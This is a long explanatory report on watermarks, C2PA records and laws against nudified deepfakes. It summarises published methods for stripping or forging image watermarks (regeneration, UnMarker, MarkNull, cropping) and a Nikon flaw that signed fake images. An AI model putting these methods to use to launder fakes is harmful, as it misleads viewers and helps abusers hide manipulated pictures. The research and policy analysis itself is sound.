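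A positive result also doesn't show how much of a picture AI changed. Constantin reports that Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI". A portrait with a slightly brighter background and a portrait with an invented body could both get this result. When Google announced an early version of its detector in *SynthID Detector* (2025), it promised that the tool would highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. This could help with pictures that combine marked and unmarked parts, but Gowal and colleagues still list such pictures as a problem for future work.

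Meta claimed that its watermark, Content Seal, would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. Reuters tested this with 40 images from Muse Image. Meta's checker recognized all of them at first, but missed more than half after reporters cropped them to a half or a third of their original size, according to *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026). The article also says the checker identified 55% of the cropped images, which contradicts that result. Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) gives 45%, which fits the rest of the account. Forty images are a small sample, but people often crop pictures, and the test needed no special skill.

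False alarms are harder for outsiders to measure. Gowal and colleagues report most of their results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome now handle more than a million requests a day. If all those pictures were unmarked, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. A public detector therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which would miss some marked pictures that are detected at the 0.1% rate.

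### Deliberate removal

Watermarks can be damaged by accident, but they can also be removed deliberately, most likely by people with something to hide. Attackers usually either regenerate the image, a method also used against protective perturbations, or make small calculated changes that mislead the detector.

WAVES, a benchmark that An and colleagues published in 2024, tested Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp against ordinary distortions and both kinds of attack. Regeneration worked well against Stable Signature, while calculated changes worked better against Tree-Ring. Gowal and colleagues note that WAVES left out several common types of noise, so its results for everyday damage are incomplete.

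UnMarker (2025) aims to defeat any watermark without knowing how it was made. It changes the frequency patterns in a picture, on the theory that every invisible watermark has to alter them. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares UnMarker with its own method, which weakens the statistical link between a picture and the noise that a diffusion model could have started from. The comparison used 100 images for each watermark. The table gives the share of bits read correctly for Stable Signature and VINE, and the share of pictures detected at a 1% false-alarm rate for Tree-Ring.

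| Watermark | No processing | JPEG | UnMarker | MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 99.8% | 79.8% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| VINE | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 64.9% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 91% | 46% | 43% |

In this test, UnMarker removed the watermark from about half of the Tree-Ring pictures but barely affected VINE watermarks. Cao and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, although they say they used the settings that UnMarker's developers published.

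MarkNull reduced Stable Signature's bit accuracy to chance, but VINE's result is less clear. If each bit is treated as a coin flip, the probability that at least 65 of 100 bits match by chance is about 1 in 570. A match of 65 bits would give some evidence to an owner who checks one suspicious picture for her own message, but a platform that screens millions of pictures would get too many false matches to rely on it.

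Pleimling and colleagues also found VINE hard to remove with general image models. The best one lowered its detection rate only from 100% to 88%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But when they cropped away 0.7% of the picture and resized it to its original dimensions, the rate fell to 6.6%. They attribute this to VINE's pattern, which is concentrated near the edges of the picture and sometimes visible there. Position seems to matter too, because VINE did no better than chance in Tang and Bharati's test after a flip, which removes no pixels.

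PRC, a watermark built into the starting noise with cryptographic methods, had the opposite weakness. In Pleimling and colleagues' test, blurring didn't affect its detection rate, but an ordinary image model cut it from 100% to 26%. A watermark's success against one kind of processing therefore doesn't reliably predict its success against another.

Cao and colleagues also tested SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, using Gemini to check for the mark. Eight of the nine removal methods worked on every picture. The ninth, a simple form of regeneration, worked on none, which shows that Gemini could find the mark in these pictures. Gowal and colleagues had prepared SynthID for this kind of weak regeneration. With 20 successes out of 20, each of the other eight methods probably has a true success rate above 86%, at least against this version of SynthID. Google may have improved its watermark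 since Imagen 3, but it can't strengthen the marks in pictures already in circulation.

Removing a mark may leave other traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a detector could usually distinguish pictures processed by six removal methods from pictures that never had a mark. In a stricter test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures had lost its watermark while still looking like the original and passing as unprocessed. Such detectors could help investigators, but the paper recommends using them only for screening. A suspicious score doesn't prove that anyone removed a watermark on purpose.

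### Can any watermark be permanent?

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. The proof applies even if the attacker knows nothing about the watermark and can't use its detector.

The attacker needs a way to judge whether a picture is still good enough for its purpose, and a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving this quality. The attacker makes a change, keeps the new picture if it is good enough, and repeats this many times. The proof also assumes that these steps can lead from one good picture to practically any other reasonably fast.

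After enough steps, the result is almost like a random choice from all good pictures and has little to do with the marked picture at the start. A useful detector must rarely flag a random unmarked picture. Let α be its false-alarm rate, and let γ measure how far the attacker's result still is from a truly random choice. The probability that the detector finds the mark is then at most:

α + γ

More steps make γ smaller, so the detection rate falls toward the false-alarm rate. Any detector that kept flagging the attacker's pictures would also flag many unmarked ones, so a better detector doesn't solve the problem.

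The premises are realistic for an AI-generated picture of a castle at sunset, because any good picture of one will do. They are less certain for an edited photo of a particular person. The attacker wants to keep the person's face, and perhaps a specific room or event, so far fewer pictures are good enough. Small random changes may then rarely produce an acceptable picture, or may not change the watermarked picture enough to remove the watermark. The proof still applies if its premises hold within this smaller set of pictures, but that can't be assumed.

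The result also does not rule out watermarks that survive specific changes, such as compression or a single AI edit, or marks that are hard, but not impossible, to remove. Gowal and colleagues at Google consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks impractical on a large scale. Such a mark can still identify most pictures from people who never try to remove it.

### Forged marks

A forged watermark can be as harmful as a missing one. If someone adds an AI company's watermark to a real photo, the person who took it may have to defend it against claims that it is fake. A politician, for example, might do this to discredit an embarrassing photo.

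In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller and colleagues forged watermarks from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two similar methods, by transferring them to real photos. They needed only one watermarked picture and a diffusion model unrelated to the one that had made it. Both watermarks depend on starting noise, which both a detector and an attacker can estimate from the picture.

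SynthID works differently, so this result doesn't show that people can forge it. Gowal and colleagues describe forgery as a threat and train the watermark to depend on the picture, which should make it harder to copy a mark from one picture to another. They don't report how often forgery succeeds. Someone could also get a misleading result without forgery by having a company's AI editor make a trivial change to a real photo, which would give the photo a genuine mark. The detector would correctly report that AI made or edited the photo, but many people would conclude that the whole scene was invented.

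An owner's mark has a related weakness. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark can erase the first and leave a new, valid message. The person who marked the photo last can then claim to own it. A fragile mark is similarly vulnerable to an abuser with access to the watermark encoder, who could edit the photo and then mark it again as if it were intact.

A watermark alone can't settle these disputes, because it doesn't show who added it or when. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could also store a short numerical summary of every picture it generates. A detector would accept a picture as the company's own only if it carried the right mark and matched a stored summary. A real photo with a forged mark would fail the second check, since the company never generated it. This would not help with a real photo that had gone through the company's editor.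 Storing summaries of billions of pictures also costs money, so the company would eventually have to delete old summaries. Owners could similarly keep a dated, signed record of the original photo and use the watermark to point to it.

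## Signed records of a photo's origin and edits

Content Credentials are dated, signed records of photos. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the technical standard for them. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the group in 2021. Unlike a watermark, a Content Credential is metadata stored in the image file next to the picture.

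### One photo, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer uses a camera that supports the C2PA standard to take a portrait of a woman speaking at a rally. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, describes what happens next, and the explainer for the later version 2.4 describes the same basic process.

The camera writes a set of statements, called *assertions*, which might give the camera model and the time, and state that a camera captured the picture. One assertion must contain a *hash* of the photo, a short number calculated from the file's data. With SHA-256, one of the methods the standard allows, the hash is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit when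 stored on a computer. The chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The record is part of the file it describes, so the camera leaves the record's own data out of the calculation. It then hashes each assertion, collects these hashes in a list called the *claim*, and signs the claim:

h = H(photo)

c = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)], where one of the assertions contains h

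s = Sign(private key, c)

H is the hash function, a₁ to aₙ are the assertions, and s is the signature. Creating the signature requires the private key, a secret number stored in the camera, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The camera also includes a certificate from an outside authority confirming who the key belongs to. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a *manifest*, the technical name for a Content Credential. If possible, the camera should also get a timestamp from an independent service to prove that the signature existed at that time.

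The photographer then crops and brightens the portrait in an editing program that supports the standard. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the program writes a second manifest. It lists both changes, identifies the camera's photo as an *ingredient* and includes a copy of the camera's manifest. The new file doesn't contain the uncropped photo, so later viewers can't check the camera's hash from it. They have to trust the editing program, which checks that hash when it opens the original and records the result in the second manifest.

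When a newspaper reader opens the picture, their software starts with the newest manifest. It hashes the photo and the assertions again, compares the results with the stored hashes, and checks the signature with the public key. It then checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trust list, such as the one C2PA maintains, and whether anyone has revoked it. The specification calls a manifest *valid* if the signature is sound and nothing has changed since the signing, and *trusted* if the certificate also leads back to the trust list. Someone who edits the portrait and signs it with a homemade certificate could produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted.

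### When the photo changes or loses its record

If someone changes a single pixel and saves the file, the photo's hash no longer matches the one in the signed record, and the software rejects the record. Saving the photo again at a lower JPEG quality has the same effect. The mismatch doesn't show which pixel changed, or whether someone brightened the background or digitally undressed a woman in the photo. According to the specification, a mismatch doesn't prove that the photo changed, because the software may have found a record that belongs to another file.

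Someone can also delete the record, and many programs do so by accident. The picture looks the same, but the reader's software has nothing to check. A screenshot usually has the same result, because the computer saves what is on the screen as a new file without copying the record. An abuser therefore needs no skill to remove a record. The signature only prevents them from altering the picture while keeping the old record intact.

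A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a photo is fake. Many cameras don't create records, and some websites delete them. C2PA's explainer gives the answer "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a picture on that basis alone.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that someone with a particular private key signed its statements about the file, and that nobody has changed either since. If the record is also trusted, an authority on the trust list has confirmed who owns the key. The key's owner is usually the maker of the device or program, since the core standard doesn't cover photographers' identities.

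The signature doesn't make the statements true. The specification distinguishes statements that the signer makes from those it only passes on, such as a caption that a user typed. The hashed data can also include a location from the photo's ordinary metadata without the signer vouching for it. The software would detect a later change to the location, but it could have been wrong from the start.

A record also can't show that a scene is real. People can stage a scene in front of the camera, or photograph a screen that shows a fake image. In both cases the camera would correctly record that it took the picture.

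A record also doesn't show that the person in the picture consented to the photo or its edits. If an AI editor that supports the standard nudified a portrait, it could still produce an entirely accurate record that names the original photo as an ingredient and lists the AI edit.

A record of the original can help when people disagree about which version is real. If the photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest had a trusted, time-stamped record from the camera, journalists could use that record as strong evidence that her neutral expression was the original. But they would need the original file, because a copy from social media would probably have lost the record.

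### How a Nikon camera signed a fake

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera create C2PA records, which it said was meant to protect people and companies from harm caused by falsified images. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw in the camera's feature for combining two exposures into one picture. The camera accepted an image from the memory card as one of the exposures without checking that it had taken that image itself, then signed the result as its own photo.

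Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, used it to get a signature on an image from another camera. The signed image passed verification in a public tool, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The cryptography worked as intended, since the camera's private key had signed the file, but the signed statement about where the picture came from was false.

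Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Fakes that were already signed would still have passed. Nikon then emailed users to say it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

Revocation works only if the software that checks a photo detects it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification sites still accepted the falsified pictures. The C2PA specification allows this because, when a file contains no revocation information, the software looks it up online only if it has a connection and its developers chose to include this step.

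Revoking a certificate can also affect honest photographers. Under the specification, a record without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when the certificate is revoked. Any genuine Z6III photo without a time-stamp would therefore lose its valid record, as the pug image would.

### Which devices and websites use the records

In February 2026, C2PA said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. In 2023, Leica sold the first camera with the feature built in, and Sony, Canon and Nikon have since added it to some of their more expensive models. Among phones, Google's Pixel 10 adds a record to the photos it takes, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds one to pictures that its owner edits with AI. Apple is also engaging with efforts to prove where photos come from, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real*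 (2026). Adobe's Photoshop and Lightroom can add records of edits, and OpenAI's image tools add records to their output.

Most people see photos on social media, where the record often disappears. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real, in a description that users had to open. Google (which owns YouTube), Meta and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) were deleting the records even though they helped run the standard as members of C2PA's steering committee.

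The test used a single video, so it can't show how often platforms label AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

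Labeling had improved in some cases by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's tools. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta AI that Instagram recognized. Meta AI marks its images with a different kind of metadata, which may explain the gap.

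A platform can label a picture correctly and still delete its signed record. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A viewer might then see an "AI" label on a portrait with no way to find out what the AI changed. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but this doesn't show that users can inspect the records there.

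News organizations lose records too. At an IPTC conference in Toronto in April 2026, speakers from CBC/Radio-Canada and Media Cluster Norway presented a plan, developed with help from more than 20 media organizations, for keeping records intact in newsrooms. According to Kaptur, older newsroom software deletes the metadata when it imports a file, and converting the file to another format breaks the hash. A photo that the photographer signed correctly can therefore still be published without a usable record.

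### Finding a lost record

A deleted record may be recoverable if the photo's owner has stored a copy of it online and linked the picture to that copy in a way that doesn't depend on metadata. C2PA calls this link a *soft binding*. It can be a watermark containing an identification number, or a *fingerprint*, a short summary of what the picture looks like. Digimarc, which sells watermarks, notes that version 2.1 of the standard added a common way for browsers and other tools to look up records through watermarks.

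A fingerprint needs no change to the photo. For a simple one, software shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 gray squares and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. Compression changes few of these 64 bits, while two unrelated photos differ in about 32 of them on average. If each bit were a coin flip, the probability that two unrelated photos differ in at most five bits would be:

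[C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 5)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 / 10¹³

A search among a billion stored photos would then give a false match only about once in 2,200 searches. False matches would be more common with real photos, because many portraits have a bright face in the middle and a darker background. This simple fingerprint would also fail if someone cropped the photo, since everything would move to different squares. Better fingerprints can handle some cropping, but probably not an edit like the fake wedding, which kept only the two men's heads.

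A successful search finds only the original photo's record. The hash in that record won't match the altered copy, and the specification doesn't allow a soft binding to replace the hash. But the record often includes a thumbnail that people can compare with the suspicious copy. They can do this only if the owner stored the record beforehand and the person checking the copy uses a tool that searches the collection where it is stored.

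### What the records can reveal

Records can reveal more than people want to share. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs software that supports C2PA. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. WITNESS warns that the records could identify her, even though she used no AI.

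The standard doesn't require a photographer's name, but a camera's signatures can still reveal who took a photo. If the camera signs every photo with the same certificate, anyone can tell that two anonymous photos came from the same camera. The camera's maker could prevent this by using a new certificate for each photo.

These records can also put the people in a photo at risk. A record can contain the time and place of a picture taken at someone's home. If a photographer blurs a witness's face before publication, the record may still include a thumbnail of the original with the face visible. When someone edits a photo, programs that support the standard are supposed to copy the source photo's record into the new file, so an altered picture of a woman could spread with the details of her original photo.

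The specification allows later programs to remove some statements from an earlier record, including thumbnails and locations. These programs must note what kind of statement they removed, and they can't remove the list of edits or the photo's hash. Deleting the whole record is simpler, but people may still be able to recover it if the photo has a watermark that leads to a stored copy.

People who worry about both fakes and privacy can keep the signed original to themselves and post a copy without the record. If someone alters the posted copy, the person who posted it can still show the original to a journalist or a court.

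### Laws on marking AI images

The EU, California and China now require AI companies to mark the images their tools produce. The companies can use C2PA records to meet some of these requirements, but the laws also cover watermarks and visible labels.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labeling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2026, with a delay to December 2 for marking by older systems | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |
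| AI companies | Must mark output so that software can detect it | Must add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Must add visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata |
| People who post AI images | Must disclose deepfakes, unless the use is personal and non-professional | No duty to label | Must declare them |
| Online platforms | A voluntary code encourages them to keep marks | Must look for records from January 1, 2027 | Must check for labels and warn users |

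The EU delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems on the market before August 2, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The deadline for those systems was December 2, 2026. On June 10, the European Commission published a code of practice on how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they follow the law. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

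Article 50 could help when a public figure posts a deceptive edit. If a member of parliament such as Julien Odoul now used AI to remove a woman's hijab and posted the picture as part of his political work, he would probably have to disclose the change. Viewers would then know the picture was altered, but they would still see her without her hijab. A stranger who undresses someone in a photo for fun would probably be exempt from disclosure because the use is personal. The editing software would still have to mark the result, but the stranger could remove the mark. The law firm Slaughter and May says it is unclear who would be liable under the act if the unmarked deepfake then spread.

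California's law applies to AI services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). That covers the largest commercial editors but leaves out small nudification apps. Public authorities enforce the law, so victims can't use it to sue. The free detection tools could still help them show that a particular company's AI made or altered a picture.

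The law's later stages address the problem in the Washington Post's test. From January 2027, large platforms must detect records that follow a widely adopted standard, show users that the records exist and avoid knowingly removing them. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add a hidden record of where a photo came from. These rules would make it easier to prove that an original is real, but only for photos from newer devices. In August 2026, legislators were considering a rewrite of the law, Senate Bill 1000. TechInformed reported that the bill would extend the law to smaller AI services and drop the requirement to offer a visible label.

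China's rules cover more of the path from the AI tool to the viewer. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), AI services must label what they produce, app stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labeling materials, and users must declare AI content when they post it. The rules also prohibit tampering with labels (Caixin Global, 2025), which gives authorities a reason to act against someone who removes a label to pass off a fake as real. But posting a nudified picture of a colleague with the required labels would comply with these rules, although other Chinese laws may prohibit the picture.

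## The liability of people who make harmful edits, and the duties of platforms that host them

Liability for a nudified picture depends more on what someone did with it, and where, than on whether it was labeled as AI-generated. A label doesn't make the picture legal to share. Suppose a man takes a photo that a coworker posted of herself in a summer dress, uses an AI editor to make her appear naked, threatens to share the result and then posts it on a social network. The table shows how the law treats each step if the woman is an adult.

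| Step | United States (federal law) | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | No specific crime | A crime since February 2026 | Depends on the country |
| Threatening to share it | Up to 18 months in prison | Up to 2 years in prison | Countries must ban threats meant to coerce her by June 2027 |
| Sharing it | Up to 2 years in prison | Up to 2 years if he wanted to distress her or sought sexual gratification, less otherwise | Countries must ban sexually explicit fakes likely to cause serious harm by June 2027 |
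| Hosting it | Platform must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Platform must remove it swiftly once it knows | Platform must act promptly once it knows, or it may be liable |

### Making, threatening and sharing

The main federal law in the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that they didn't consent to publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting. Prosecutors must also show that the picture isn't a matter of public concern, and that publishing it harmed the person or was meant to. Psychological harm is enough, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the picture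 was real.

For a picture of a minor, prosecutors must instead prove intent to humiliate, harass or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery carries a sentence of up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. Threats involving real intimate pictures carry the same maximum sentences as publishing them.

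The act leaves two gaps in the coworker's case. It doesn't cover making the picture, so the man commits no crime under it until he threatens her or publishes the result. It also doesn't define "publish", so a court might have to decide whether sending the picture privately to one colleague counts.

Older federal laws against child abuse material already cover altered photos of real children. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse material at home, but only if it doesn't depict a real child, as Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The ruling therefore wouldn't protect someone who altered a classmate's photo.

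James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. The Justice Department said he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He made over 700 images of real victims and animated characters and posted them to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. One woman told the police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. These included threats and, according to court records, fake pictures of her having sex with relatives.

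Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His sentence is a poor guide to the usual punishment for posting a nudified photo, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* identifies the forgery charge as the one for adult victims. That charge carries at most two years, so most of his sentence must come from the other crimes. He was also unusually easy to trace, since he contacted his victims directly. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts say such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

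The authorities can also act against the websites. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized domains that had published forged nude pictures and videos of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). There seem to be no official figures yet for how many people prosecutors have charged under the act.

England and Wales have gone further than the United States by making it a crime just to create a fake intimate image. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 has covered sharing such images since January 2024. Parliament later made it an offense to create one of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the creator meant to share the image or cause distress. But the police may never learn about an image that stays on the creator's computer.

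A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member countries to ban fake images in which a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities. The requirement covers someone who makes or alters such an image only if they then make it accessible to the public. Countries can adopt stricter laws.

### Suing the person who did it

A criminal case depends on a prosecutor, so victims also want to be able to sue. Since 2022, Americans have had a federal right to sue people who share real intimate pictures of them without consent. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would extend this right to forgeries.

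Under the bill, the coworker could sue the man for sharing the picture, for making or keeping it intending to share it, or for knowingly requesting and receiving it. She could also sue him for making it even if he never meant to share it, but she would then have to show that he knew or recklessly ignored that she hadn't consented, and that the picture harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

She could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. She could instead claim her actual losses plus any profit he made. To establish the profit, she would only have to prove his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses. A court could also award punitive damages, order him to delete the picture and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation, or from turning 18 if that is later.

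Someone charged under the Take It Down Act could argue that a large "AI" stamp makes the picture distinguishable from a real photo. Under the proposed DEFIANCE Act, a picture that otherwise looks real would count as a forgery regardless of what its label or context implied.

The DEFIANCE Act had not become law as of December 2, 2026, and was still awaiting a vote in the House of Representatives, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), an unofficial tracker. Two weeks earlier, Paris Hilton had returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote. She told reporters that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The digital rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start over if the House doesn't act before its December break.

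Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits under an earlier version of the bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, argues that the current bill targets the people who make and spread the images, not the platforms. The bill's text mostly supports this reading, since it requires a defendant to have acted knowingly. Section 230, a US law, also generally shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

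The more common problem will probably be finding the person who made the edit or getting them to pay. The Senate found that victims may be unable to determine who made a picture. A judgment for $150,000 against an anonymous account or a teenager with no money may be worth nothing.

### The 48-hour rule and its European counterparts

Victims who can't identify the person responsible can still ask a platform to remove the picture. Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the victim believes in good faith that it was posted without their consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

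The rule covers public websites and apps that mainly carry content from users. It excludes email, internet providers, and sites that choose their own content and have only incidental comment sections, such as online newspapers. That last exception doesn't apply to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate pictures.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. The FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid request or provide no way to make one. Its guidance to companies, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests giving each request a tracking number and keeping the victim informed. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to complain once 48 hours have passed without a removal or a response.

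A platform that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 1,000 requests could cost a platform about $53 million. That would badly hurt a small company but might barely affect a large one.

The FTC's best-known action so far is a set of warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The FTC wrote that the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for requesting removals, but that this wasn't a formal finding of a violation. The agency doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the act yet, and there seem to be no official figures for how many pictures platforms have removed because of it.

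In Britain, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Platforms must assess the risk that users will share illegal intimate images, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove the images swiftly once they know about them. Ofcom can fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Unlike the American rule, the British law requires platforms to take steps before a victim complains.

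The EU's Digital Services Act applies to all illegal content, not only intimate pictures. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, and a platform that knows about such content but doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. A platform that removes content must tell the user who posted it why, and larger companies must let that user challenge the decision. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks from their services. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The act itself doesn't define which edits are illegal, so a platform may have to remove a picture in France that is lawful in another member country.

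### The free-speech objection

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that nonconsensual intimate images are a serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". She worries that a law aimed at these images creates a much broader system for removing speech. President Trump added to these concerns in March 2025 by telling Congress that he planned to use the law for himself.

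Critics have several good arguments based on the text of the act. Publishing a forgery isn't a crime if the picture concerns a matter of public interest, but the removal rule has no such exception. It also has no procedure for the person who posted a picture to object, and no specific penalty for a false request. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from lawsuits, while one that wrongly leaves a picture up may have to pay.

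The penalty gives platforms an incentive to remove reported pictures without investigating. If a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that leaving up a reported picture would cost it the maximum penalty, the expected cost is about $531. Few pictures earn a platform that much, so removing one costs less than paying someone to investigate for an hour. The real risk is probably lower, because the FTC would have to bring a case, and the act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply".

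Supporters of fast removal can answer that the rule covers a narrow category of pictures, and that people rarely need a realistic nude to criticize a politician. Delay also harms the victim much more than a mistaken removal harms most other users, because nobody can recall the copies of a nudified picture that strangers save before it comes down, while a platform can restore a lawful picture a week later.

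These are strong arguments for removing a picture quickly, but they don't justify denying an appeal to the person who posted it. Congress could require platforms to explain removals and restore lawful pictures, much as the EU does, and could penalize people who knowingly send false requests. If it kept the 48-hour deadline, neither change would leave a nudified picture online longer.

### How hash matching finds copies

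A removal request covers a picture on only one platform, and copies may soon appear on others. Victims can use StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, to look for copies on several platforms at once. The FTC recommends it in advice that the Hays Post (2026) reprinted.

The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, where the software calculates a hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it on to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. The companies compare it with hashes of the pictures on their own services. If they find a match, they check whether the picture breaks their rules and can then remove it. StopNCII is for adults. Take It Down, a similar American service, is for people whose pictures date from before they turned 18. It is older than the act of the same name and separate from it.

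These services need a hash that stays nearly the same when someone saves the picture again, unlike the hashes in Content Credentials. For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, a *perceptual hash* that Meta released in 2019. It describes the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and companies often count a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. PDQ can therefore still match a picture after compression or resizing. The hash is far too short to contain the picture itself.

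But a new edit of the same photo can escape detection. In the simple 64-bit fingerprint for finding lost Content Credentials, for example, each bit records whether one square of the picture is brighter than average. If an abuser runs the edit again and gets a different body and background, the new content might fill 40 of the 64 squares. About half of those 40 bits, or roughly 20, would change by chance, even though the woman's face is the same. A system that allows five differences would miss the picture. Allowing 20 would catch it, but would also match many unrelated photos.

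Cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture can have a similar effect. The victim also needs a copy of the picture to calculate the hash. Participating companies can't search private chats they can't read or sites outside the program. The Take It Down Act doesn't solve the problem of new edits either, because it only requires platforms to look for identical copies. It doesn't specify whether a picture saved at a lower quality is still identical.

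### Edits that the intimate-image laws miss

The laws on intimate images work best for full nudity, but many of the edits people asked Grok for didn't involve it. The Take It Down Act takes its definition of an intimate picture from the 2022 law, which covers uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses and adult female nipples, certain images of sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary bikini picture like the one of Julie Yukari doesn't meet that definition, however humiliating it is, so X could leave it online without breaking the 48-hour rule.

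The definition in England and Wales is broader and includes breasts, buttocks and genitals covered only by underwear, so a picture of a woman in lingerie can be illegal. A court might treat a small bikini the same way because it covers a similar area.

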